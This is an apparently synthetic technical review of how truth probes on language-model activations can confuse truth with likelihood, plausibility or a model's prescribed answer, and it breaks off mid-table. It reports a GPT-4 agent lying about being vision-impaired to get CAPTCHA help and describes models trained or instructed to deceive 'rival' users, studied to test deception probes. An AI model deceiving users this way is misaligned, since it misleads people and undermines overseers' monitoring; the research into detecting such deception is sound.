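# Separating truth from likelihood and plausibility in language-model truth probes: experimental designs and what they have shown

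## How truth and probability come to be confused in probes

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations and scores whether a statement is true. Researchers are interested in such probes because a model's output sometimes seems to contradict the information inside it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case documented by OpenAI, in which an agent based on GPT-4 told a person that it was vision-impaired to get help with a CAPTCHA, after writing in its scratchpad that it should not reveal that it was a robot. A probe that tracked truth could flag the false sentence without relying on anything the model wrote. However, true statements are usually also more probable than false ones, and a language model computes probabilities, so a probe can separate true statements from false ones quite well while responding only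 to probability.

### Tokens, probabilities and activations

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model maps each token to a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, so the vector for "bat" changes if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token that could come next.

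The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplying these next-token probabilities together. The products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the text.

A model's activations are the vectors that pass between its layers, one for each token at each layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities from these vectors, so they must contain information about what is probable. This does not establish whether they also contain information about truth.

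### Training and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe, an experimenter needs statements with known truth values. Marks and Tegmark used templates to write statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They ran the statements through models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family and kept one activation vector per statement. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this was the layer-15 vector over the closing full stop. They chose it after an experiment in which they took activations from a prompt that ended with a true claim (Toronto is in Canada) and inserted them, one position and one layer at a time, into the same prompt with a false claim (Chicago is in Canada). The end of the statement was one of the places where the swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

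The probe is then a direction θ in the space of activations, and its score for an activation x is the dot product θ·x. Logistic regression finds θ by optimisation, adjusting it until σ(θ·x), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and takes the arrow from the second average to the first:

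θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark favour this version, which they call mass-mean probing, because logistic regression can tilt its direction away from the truth feature when another feature overlaps with it. When the test items come from the same distribution as the training items, they add a correction by the inverse covariance matrix, which makes the method equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. Other probes use linear support vector machines or small neural networks, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes. All these methods get their information about truth only from the labels, so they can use any feature whose average value differs between the statements labelled true and those labelled false.

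The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. Three true and three false statements make nine such pairs, and a probe that orders eight of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.89. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe is tracking something that correlates with falsehood in that test set. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, using a direction fitted on only fifty question-answer triples.

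### Three measures of likelihood

From here on, "likelihood" means the probability a given model assigns to a text in its context. Researchers can measure it in more than one way.

The total log-probability is the sum above, which *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) uses for single sentences. Each extra token makes the total more negative, so long sentences look improbable. The length-normalised version divides the total by the number of tokens, and *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of sentence pairs, uses it to reduce this bias. The third measure is the log-probability of only the final word, given everything before it.

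Take the true sentence "The city of Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso" and set it beside a false one about Paris. Suppose that a model splits the African city's name into four tokens and its country's into three. The figures here are invented, but nothing about them is strange:

| Sentence | Tokens | Total | Per token | Final name, given the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso (true) | 12 | −22.5 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
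| The city of Paris is in Italy (false) | 7 | −20.5 | −2.9 | −4.0 |

The false sentence has about seven times the total probability of the true one, because the model assigns a low probability to the rare city name in the true sentence. The true sentence scores higher on the other two measures. Part of its advantage on the per-token measure comes from how "Ouagadougou" is split into tokens. After the first token, the remaining ones are nearly certain, which raises the average.

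The same thing happens with real models. Kauf and colleagues gave six models the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", sometimes after a line about the girl dressing up as a canary and sometimes after a line that didn't explain the beak. Across a hundred such items, the key word ("beak") was more probable after the helpful line than after the unhelpful one in 90 to 99% of cases, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76 to 84%. After the odd word, the models adjusted and sometimes assigned the rest of the sentence a higher probability following the unhelpful line than following the helpful one.

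A claim to have controlled for likelihood is therefore incomplete without the measure used. The one exception is when two sentences differ only in their last word. The preceding words then contribute equally to both totals, so the difference in total log-probability equals the difference in the last word's log-probability.

Even the final-word measure is subject to surface form competition, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) names as a reason why naive comparisons of probability can mislead. A model may divide the probability of a single answer among "America", "the USA" and "the United States", so each may be less probable than a wrong answer that has only one name.

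### Truth, likelihood, plausibility and frequency

Most probe studies use "truth" to mean factuality, or whether the world is as a statement describes it. Three other properties tend to correlate with factuality.

Likelihood depends on the model and the context. Marks and Tegmark point out that after the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though the resulting sentence is false. Among the several datasets in which they measured the correlation between truth and log-probability, it was strongly positive in some and strongly negative in others.

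Plausibility is how believable people find a claim, and a plausible claim can be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a state-of-the-art open model for Kalai's birthday three times, and it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are plausible but wrong, since he was born in autumn. Plausibility also differs from likelihood. Nobody doubts that people breathe, but writers seldom mention it, so breathing appears in text less often than it happens. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses this example. For frequent pairs of words, it cites a rank correlation of 0.6 between probabilities from a large web corpus and human plausibility ratings, so the two are related but with room for many exceptions.

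Word frequency is how often a word occurs, regardless of context. A false statement can end in a very common word, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China." A probe can pick up on frequency if its dataset is built carelessly. If most true statements in a dataset ended in "China", for example, the word alone would predict the label. To avoid this, Marks and Tegmark sampled the countries for their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones.

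Some neighbours of truth are harder to pull away. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### Why true text tends to be more probable

The simplest reason is that a fact has one right answer and many wrong ones, so writers who get it right agree, while errors vary from writer to writer. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) build this pattern into a toy dataset in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Every subject has one correct attribute. Each training text contains two subject-attribute pairs, and with probability ρ both attributes are correct; otherwise both are drawn at random from a set of A attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first pair was correct should give the second subject's correct attribute the probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each wrong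 one (1 − ρ)/A. In their main experiment (ρ = 0.99, A = 512), the correct attribute is then about fifty thousand times as probable as any particular wrong one.

In the toy world, correct statements also tend to occur together, so a model can predict the second attribute better if it registers whether the first was correct. Ravfogel and colleagues show that this improvement is largest when ρ is one half, and that small transformers trained on such data learn to separate true from false statements along a linear direction. They also looked for this clustering in news articles in which annotators had marked the factual status of each event mention. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certain-false", and two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. An event mention with that label is not the same as a false sentence, so I would take this as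 indirect support at best. But if this explanation is right, likelihood is correlated with truth because of what people write, and a model may also represent truth because doing so improves its estimates of likelihood.

To study why models generate errors, Kalai and colleagues treat a model as a probability distribution over plausible strings, some valid and some erroneous. They then use likelihood as a truth detector, classifying a string as valid if its probability exceeds one over the number of possible errors. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which this detector misclassifies. The detector can do well on facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but not on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and a correct date that occurs once or never in the training data looks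 much like the others. This holds even if the training data contain no errors. Obscure facts are therefore a natural place to look for cases where likelihood and truth diverge.

### Log-probability as an estimate of plausibility

Kauf and colleagues (2024) tested how closely likelihood follows plausibility, using minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. They took base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT) and counted how often the more plausible sentence received the higher total log-probability. For pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", it did so in 93 to 97% of cases, while human raters scored 100%. For pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the models scored 91 to 93% and people 99%. Pairs that swapped two people ("The nanny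 tutored the boy", "The boy tutored the nanny") were harder, with the models at 71 to 82% and people at 95%. Asking the models directly which sentence was more plausible mostly worked worse, and Falcon and MPT answered at chance whatever the prompt.

Comparing sentences within pairs matters because a string's probability depends on both how probable its message is and how the message is worded, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because few stories are about anyone named Cordelia. The sentences in a close pair have nearly the same message, so its effect on their probabilities mostly cancels out. Across unrelated sentences, differences in message remain and can outweigh the property under study. The paper is about grammar, but the same reasoning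 applies to truth.

Later tests have narrowed the 2024 result. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) noted that in earlier tests the possible event was usually also the typical one, and its key word usually fitted the topic. They built pairs in which the possible event was atypical and the impossible one used a word that fitted the topic. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is odd but possible, while the same sentence ending in "brake" is impossible but on topic. On such pairs every model they tested scored at or below chance, in both English and Mandarin, and larger models did no better. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the possible sentence the higher probability in every pair of the easiest kind (a cure discovered by "the doctor" or by "the stamp") but in only 29% of the hardest ("the guest" or "the medication").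 Word frequency also affected the results. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) found that Turkish speakers use plausibility to decide which noun an ambiguous clause describes, but that language models, judged by their log-probabilities, do not. The 2024 accuracies still hold for the pairs tested, but in general log-probability tracks plausibility mainly when typicality and topic both favour the plausible sentence.

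*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fitted difference-of-means directions to separate probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events (chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday"). In models of two billion parameters or more, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did. Activations therefore carry something like plausibility that sentence probability does not fully capture, and a truth probe could pass every test that rules out likelihood and still be detecting plausibility.

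### What would count as evidence

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting likelihood rather than truth. A high AUROC on ordinary statements can't rule this out, because a likelihood detector would score well on them too. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports that its direction beats a log-probability baseline, but that comparison rules out only one measure of likelihood. A probe may respond to another measure, or to a cleaner version of the same one with the noise from length and rare names removed. Truth probes can also pick up features other than likelihood. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes in a model's early layers mostly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

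Better evidence comes from data on which the two explanations predict different scores. A pure likelihood detector must score below 0.5 when the false items are more probable, and 0.5 when true and false items are equally probable, while a truth detector stays high in both cases. The training data must also separate truth from likelihood, since a probe trained where the two always agree could have learned either (a problem known as aliasing).

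Researchers have tried several ways to separate truth from probability. Negating a statement reverses its truth but often leaves the familiar, probable wording in place. As a control, a probe can be trained on text that is merely likely or unlikely and contains no facts. Other datasets pair sentences that differ in one word, which changes the truth value while topic and phrasing stay nearly the same. A misleading context can make the false answer to a question more probable than the true one. Implausible truths and plausible falsehoods separate truth from what people would expect. Researchers can also select true and false items with nearly equal log-probability, or use regression to remove whatever log-probability can predict.

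## What a probe's training data can and cannot tell apart

If every true statement in a training set is likely and every false one is unlikely, labeling the statements by truth gives the same ones and zeros as labeling them by likelihood. A truth probe and a likelihood probe fitted to the same activations by the same procedure will therefore have the same direction θ, and these statements can't show whether θ tracks truth or likelihood. Held-out statements from the same set don't help, because they follow the same pattern. Researchers need unlikely truths and likely falsehoods to distinguish the two.

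Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls aliasing perfect when the two labels agree on every training item, as they do here. The calculation may well have a single best solution, but the meaning of the resulting score is still ambiguous. The solution can also mix truth and likelihood, in which case it is neither a truth probe nor a likelihood probe.

The concern that a probe may detect something correlated with its target concept, rather than the concept itself, is older than truth probes. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes text classifiers trained so that their internal representations lacked a certain concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task, a probe for it scored about 50%, as it should. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation grew, although the concept was still absent.

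### A model with two features

A small invented model shows how much damage a correlation can do. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let l be +1 for a likely statement and −1 for an unlikely one. Half the statements are true, half are likely, and r is the correlation between t and l. The activation for a statement is

x = t·u + l·v + noise

where u and v are perpendicular vectors standing for truth and likelihood. Among the true statements l averages r, and among the false ones it averages −r. The group means are therefore u + r·v and −(u + r·v), and the difference-of-means probe is twice u + r·v. Leaving out the factor of two, which doesn't affect any ranking, a statement's score is

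score = |u|²·t + r·|v|²·l + noise

Likelihood therefore enters the score in proportion to its correlation with truth and to how strongly the activations represent it. Let |u|² = 1 and |v|² = 2. With r = 0.95, 975 of every 1,000 training statements follow the pattern and 25 break it. Without the noise, the scores are:

| Statement | Probe trained with r = 0.95 | Probe trained with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
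| True and likely | +2.9 | +1 |
| True but unlikely | −0.9 | +1 |
| False but likely | +0.9 | −1 |
| False and unlikely | −2.9 | −1 |

The probe trained with r = 0.95 ranks likely falsehoods above unlikely truths. Its training set contained 25 counterexamples, but they barely move the averages. On balanced training data (r = 0), the likelihood term vanishes and the score depends only on truth.

Adding random noise with a variance of 1 in every direction makes it possible to compute AUROCs from these scores. In the table below, the ordinary test set has the same correlation of 0.95 between truth and likelihood. In the matched set, all statements are equally likely. In the reversed set, every true statement is unlikely and every false one is likely.

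| Correlation in the training data | Ordinary test set | Matched test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The balanced probe does worse than the other two on ordinary statements because it does not use a feature that predicts the label there. A researcher who chooses between probes by their validation scores on ordinary statements would therefore pick a confounded one.

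In a matched set, all statements are equally likely, so the likelihood term is constant and true statements outscore false ones by 2|u|² whatever the training correlation was. A matched set therefore tests whether truth contributes to the score at all, while a reversed set tests whether truth outweighs likelihood. A score of 0.5 on a reversed set is hard to interpret. The probe in the middle row of the table gets this score even though it responds to truth as much as the others do, because the contributions of truth and likelihood cancel exactly on reversed items.

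A high score on a reversed set alone does not show that a probe detects truth either. True statements in such a set tend to be the unlikely ones, so a probe that detects unlikely text would also score high. A probe trained only on reversed data (r = −0.95) would learn to detect unlikely text and would then invert on ordinary statements. Training on balanced data avoids both errors, and a test needs both ordinary and reversed items, scored separately. Pooling all four kinds of statement in equal numbers gives the probe from the top row an AUROC of 0.70, which makes it look like a mediocre truth probe and hides the inversion.

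The fitting method also matters, provided that truth and likelihood disagree on some training items. The inverse-covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark use on in-distribution data reduces the weight on any feature that varies among the true statements or among the false ones. In the model, with r = 0.95 and the noise variance cut to 0.1, it raises the score of an unlikely truth from −0.9 to about +0.36. With a noise variance of 1, the score reaches only −0.59, so the probe still inverts. If truth and likelihood agree on every training item, likelihood doesn't vary within either group, so the correction can't reduce its weight.

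Real factual datasets lie between these cases. Marks and Tegmark report correlations between truth and log-probability of 0.85 for their statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish translations. Pooling statements with their negations is one way to lower the correlation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found a structure similar to the two-feature model in real activations. Training a probe on affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that reverses under negation.

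A researcher testing which of two labels a probe follows also needs enough items on which the labels disagree. Jayabahu gives a lower bound on the sample size. If the labels agree on a fraction p of the items, getting n disagreements takes at least about n/(1 − p) items. Getting 25 disagreements takes 500 items when the labels agree 95% of the time and 2,500 when they agree 99%. If the labels always agree, no sample is large enough, and the researcher has to construct items on which they differ.

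### When balancing does not recover truth

The model depends on the activations containing a separate truth component, and there is evidence that they sometimes lack one, at least in a usable form. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied a different confounder, a language model's judgement of its own answer. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then judged in a separate turn whether each answer was correct. Lu kept only the confident judgements and compared correct answers that the model had judged wrong with wrong answers that it had judged correct.

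Lu uses nearly the same equations as those above, but with self-judgement in place of likelihood. They imply that a probe fitted only on answers where correctness and self-judgement agree will, on average, score wrong but endorsed answers higher than correct but rejected ones whenever the self-judgement component is larger than the correctness component. In the experiment, Lu also fitted difference-of-means probes on correctness labels alone, using all the retained answers, and tested probes fitted on maths on films, and vice versa. In all eight transfers, the probes tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones, with AUROCs for that ordering between 0.567 and 0.874.

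Lu then fitted a second direction to remove the confounder, self-judgement. This direction averages the correct-minus-wrong difference among endorsed answers and the same difference among rejected answers, so self-judgement should cancel. In the two-feature model, this would leave only u. In practice, the direction tended to rank correct answers below wrong ones in all eight transfers (AUROC 0.167 to 0.441), and even without transfer it beat chance in only one of eight cases.

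One possible reason is that the language model was confidently mistaken about the answers in the conflict cases, so its activations may have held little information about which were correct. That would explain scores near 0.5 but not scores well below it. Those lower scores may arise because self-judgement and correctness have overlapping directions, or because the yes/no label is too coarse to remove all of the self-judgement. Either way, balanced labels guarantee an unconfounded probe only if the theoretical model's assumptions hold.

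### The ally and rival game

A probe trained only where a model answers truthfully could be learning either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, counting only questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while those on later layers were less predictable.

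Jayabahu tested the same ambiguity in a game where the two labels separate completely. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The user's message also sets a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with a single letter. The letters and their order change randomly between trials, so no letter consistently stands for either answer.

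On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, and on rival trials they are opposites. This gives an exact result about any probe fitted on ally trials only:

1. The truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are the same list on ally trials, so fitting to either one produces the same probe, and therefore the same scores on rival trials.
2. On rival trials, changing from truth labels to prescribed-answer labels turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. Each pair that the probe ordered correctly now counts as wrong, and each wrong pair as correct. Ties count one half either way.
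3. An AUROC of a for truth therefore becomes 1 − a for the prescribed answer, and the two always sum to one.

The sum holds to within rounding error in Jayabahu's measurements, but this checks only the software, because the result follows from the labels. The sum also means that "the truth probe failed on rival trials" and "the prescribed-answer probe succeeded on rival trials" can describe the same finding.

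For the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning. Truthful answers to allies earned +1 and false answers to rivals +1.5, while the opposite choices cost 1 and 2. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial. Jayabahu then fitted logistic-regression probes to predict the true bit from the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. One probe saw about 350 ally trials and the other saw 700 trials of both kinds, all labelled with the true bit. About 150 held-out rival trials served as the test. These are the final-layer results, with some of the other models:

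| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (mean of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same bit to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
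| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same bit to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The labels coincide on ally trials in every row, yet the ally-fitted probe inverts in the first four rows and not in the last two. Aliasing therefore allows an inversion but doesn't guarantee one. Whether the probe inverts also depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27 of 42. In every inverting case that Jayabahu plotted by layer, an ally-fitted probe from an earlier layer ranked rival trials perfectly, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found in middle layers.

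In the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine between the directions of the mixed-fit and ally-fitted probes is between 0.53 and 0.59. The mixed-fit probe is therefore not the ally-fitted probe with its sign changed, which would give a cosine of −1.

Jayabahu's mixed-fit probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-fitted one, including labelled rival trials, and the experiment did not compare the two with equal amounts of data. It therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the true bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

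The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a variant, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed-fit probe on an instructed Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This makes copying a less likely explanation for the variant. But the instructed model answered only 73% of ally trials correctly and deceived on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to train a reliable deceiver on this task with reinforcement learning failed. The main result, in which one probe scores near zero and the other scores perfectly on a model that always deceives, has so far been shown only for a stated bit.

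### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts or checkpoints by fitting a new probe for each. Jayabahu shows that this can create differences that don't appear when a single probe is used throughout. Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, played a version of the game without letter codes under fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted a reference probe on ally trials from one wording and scored the other fourteen in two ways.

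On rival trials, probes refitted for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen reference probe gave 0.875 to 1.000. The largest gap was on a wording where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same activations. The low score therefore came from the direction the refitted probe happened to learn, rather than from the wording inverting the model's representation of truth. Both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so validation on those trials could not have revealed the problem.

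It makes sense to report results from both frozen and refitted probes, since a frozen probe can fail because the representation has changed, and a refitted probe can differ because the fit has changed. When Jayabahu applied mixed-fit probes trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit on the reward-trained Gemma, they scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

### What a below-chance score means

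A score of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the items almost perfectly in reverse, so the activations must contain something that separates true from false on that test set. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.994. The low score is not a sign that the model has hidden or erased the truth. If the model had erased all trace of the true bit, the probe would score about 0.5.

A probe that scores below chance on a reversed set may be tracking something other than truth. The true statements in such a set are the unlikely ones, so a probe that tracks only likelihood scores near zero, and flipping its sign makes it rank every item correctly. A below-chance score therefore does not identify the confounder or show whether the model represents truth separately. In Jayabahu's game, the evidence that the true bit remained available comes from the mixed-fit probe.

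Jayabahu cites two published below-chance results for deception probes, AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused them. An average that close to 0.5 could also come from a mix of good and inverted probes.

### From prescribed answers to likelihood

Jayabahu's confounder is the answer that the task prescribes, not the likelihood of a text. The identification argument requires only that two labels agree on the training items, so it applies unchanged to likelihood. The effect sizes do not transfer, because the labels in the game agree or disagree completely, while likelihood is a matter of degree and only partly correlated with truth. The AUROCs for truth and likelihood therefore need not sum to one, and a real training set usually contains some items on which truth and likelihood disagree.

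The probe's position may also matter. In the game, the probe reads the model's state just before the answer, where a model trained to deceive is preparing a false reply. A probe at the end of a finished statement reads a different state, and there is no particular reason to expect likelihood to dominate that state as thoroughly.

The game also leaves one form of likelihood uncontrolled. If the model always plays as prescribed, the prescribed answer is also its most probable answer, so a probe that tracks one gets the same score as a probe that tracks the other. Separating them would require trials where the model makes mistakes, and Jayabahu does not report a comparison on such trials.

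One of the side experiments is closer to the problem with factual statements because its confounder is a property of the text. In the comparison task, the bit depends on which of two quantities is larger and on whether the rule is "more" or "fewer". When every training prompt used the "more" rule, the bit depended only on which quantity was larger, and a probe scored 1.000 by layer 8. With the rule reversed, the frozen probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. Training on both rules removed the shortcut, and the probe at layer 8 then scored near chance, so the earlier perfect score had come entirely from a surface feature.

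Likelihood may be the easier confounder to deal with in practice, because collecting unlikely truths and likely falsehoods requires only a source of facts and the model's own probabilities. Mixed fitting in the game needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which people monitoring the model may not have until they first detect such deception.

### Decoding, tracking and use

Papers on truth probes can make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

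The weakest claim is that truth can be decoded, meaning that some probe can recover it from the activations. Jayabahu's mixed-fit probes establish this for the secret bit. A high score on ordinary statements would not establish it, because a probe could get that score by tracking likelihood alone.

A reversed set tests whether a particular probe tracks truth, which is a stronger claim than that truth can be decoded from the activations. The ally-fitted probe on Gemma-2-9B did not track truth, even though another probe could decode the bit from the same activations. A probe that does well on ordinary items but inverts on reversed ones does not track truth across both. If it does well on both, likelihood alone cannot explain its success, though another confounder still might. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that, on one model, an existing probe had a close to perfect AUROC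 on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 in another condition. Nearly all the older probes in that study fell below chance when truth conflicted with compliance, while a new probe trained on data that separated the confounders scored perfectly. Its developers say this is not very surprising, since they built the training data for that purpose.

A third claim is that the model uses the information. No set of labelled statements can test this, so researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish translations. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction trained on city statements scored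 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the translation statements about equally well.

In Jayabahu's game, the mixed-fit direction was the better truth probe but had the weaker effect on the model's answers. On the instructed Gemma-2-9B, pushing layer-32 activations along the ally-fitted direction moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals, on trials where the bit was 1, between 16% and 93%. The mixed-fit direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. Even the larger effect is hard to interpret, because on those trials a push towards answering "1" makes the model more truthful even if the push has nothing to do with truth. Removing a fitted truth direction from the activations left the model's behaviour unchanged, but this result is also inconclusive, because a newly fitted probe could still recover the bit perfectly.

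## Negated statements and likely-text controls

Marks and Tegmark produced unlikely truths and likely falsehoods by inserting "not" into ordinary statements. They also assembled texts that state no facts and have likely or unlikely endings, so a probe trained on them can learn about likelihood but has no truth labels. Later studies have reused both sets. The negated statements have led to a dispute, because "not" changes other things in a model's activations besides likelihood.

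### How "not" reverses the correlation

The city statements come in pairs, one placing a city in its own country and the other somewhere else. The translation statements follow a template, as in "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false, since it means "chair"). Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with more than one good translation. Adding "not" to every statement gives two more datasets with opposite labels and nearly the same wording.

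Marks and Tegmark then measured how a statement's truth value correlates with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it:

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability | Implied AUROC of a pure likelihood detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

The last column is this report's own calculation. If log-probabilities are normally distributed with equal variance among the true and the false statements, a correlation of r implies an AUROC of Φ(√2·r/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that responded only to likelihood would therefore score very well on the affirmative sets and fail badly on the negated ones.

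The reversal happens because a city and its country often appear together in text, with or without a "not" between them. The model therefore still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". As a result, the false statement ends in a probable word, while a true one, such as "The city of Paris is not in Italy", ends in an improbable word because writers hardly ever deny that Paris is in Italy.

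However, "not" does change the model's probabilities. Both versions of the city set contain the same names, so rare names should add about the same noise to each. If they do, the gap in log-probability between right and wrong countries is about half as large after "not in" as after "in", and pooling the two versions lowers the correlation from 0.85 to at most 0.25. Training on the pooled set should therefore remove most of the confounding by likelihood.

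### A probe trained on likelihood

The "likely" set contains 10,000 texts. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B, an older model than the ones they probed, generate passages of up to 100 tokens with no prompt. They chose either the model's most probable final token or its 100th most probable. One likely example is a market report that breaks off at "This study covers the latent demand outlook for". An unlikely one is a programmer's question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together".

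They trained probes on this set, on the city statements with and without their negations, and on comparisons of number words ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") with and without the matching "smaller than" statements. They then tested every probe on all their true/false datasets. Adding the negated city statements to the training data raised the average accuracy, mostly because the probes improved on negated translations. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified over 95% of the affirmative translations correctly. Likelihood also predicts the labels of the affirmative translations almost perfectly, so this result, though impressive as transfer between topics, is only weak evidence that the probes weren't relying on likelihood.

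Probes trained on the likely set did well on the affirmative translations and worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are opposed, as expected of a likelihood detector. This indicates that the activations contain a linear likelihood signal that carries over from model-written passages to short factual sentences but gives wrong answers on negated statements. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements largely avoid those wrong answers, so they must be using something besides likelihood. This is the paper's best evidence that truth probes don't simply detect probable text.

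The likely set covers only a narrow kind of likelihood, though. Its labels depend only on a text's final token, which is either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The 100th often hardly fits the sentence, whereas a false city statement still ends in a grammatical country name. Many texts in the set also break off mid-sentence, while the factual statements end in a full stop, so the probe is applied to a different kind of final token. A detector trained on the probability of whole sentences might behave differently.

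In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes on the likely set at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the truth datasets. They compared probes on ordinary activations with probes on "centroids", vectors that summarise how a part of the network transforms its input near a given point. The centroid probes generalised better, which they take as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But a cleaner likelihood signal would also raise scores wherever likely statements are true. A better likelihood detector should do worse on the negated sets, so only an improvement there would favour their interpretation.

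### Pushing activations along the likelihood direction

Marks and Tegmark included the likelihood direction in their intervention experiment on Spanish translations, where an effect of 0 means no change in the model's answer and 1 means a complete switch. Each prompt gave two translations already marked TRUE or FALSE, then a new translation statement and the words "This statement is:". They added a direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. The difference-of-means directions had these effects:

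| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
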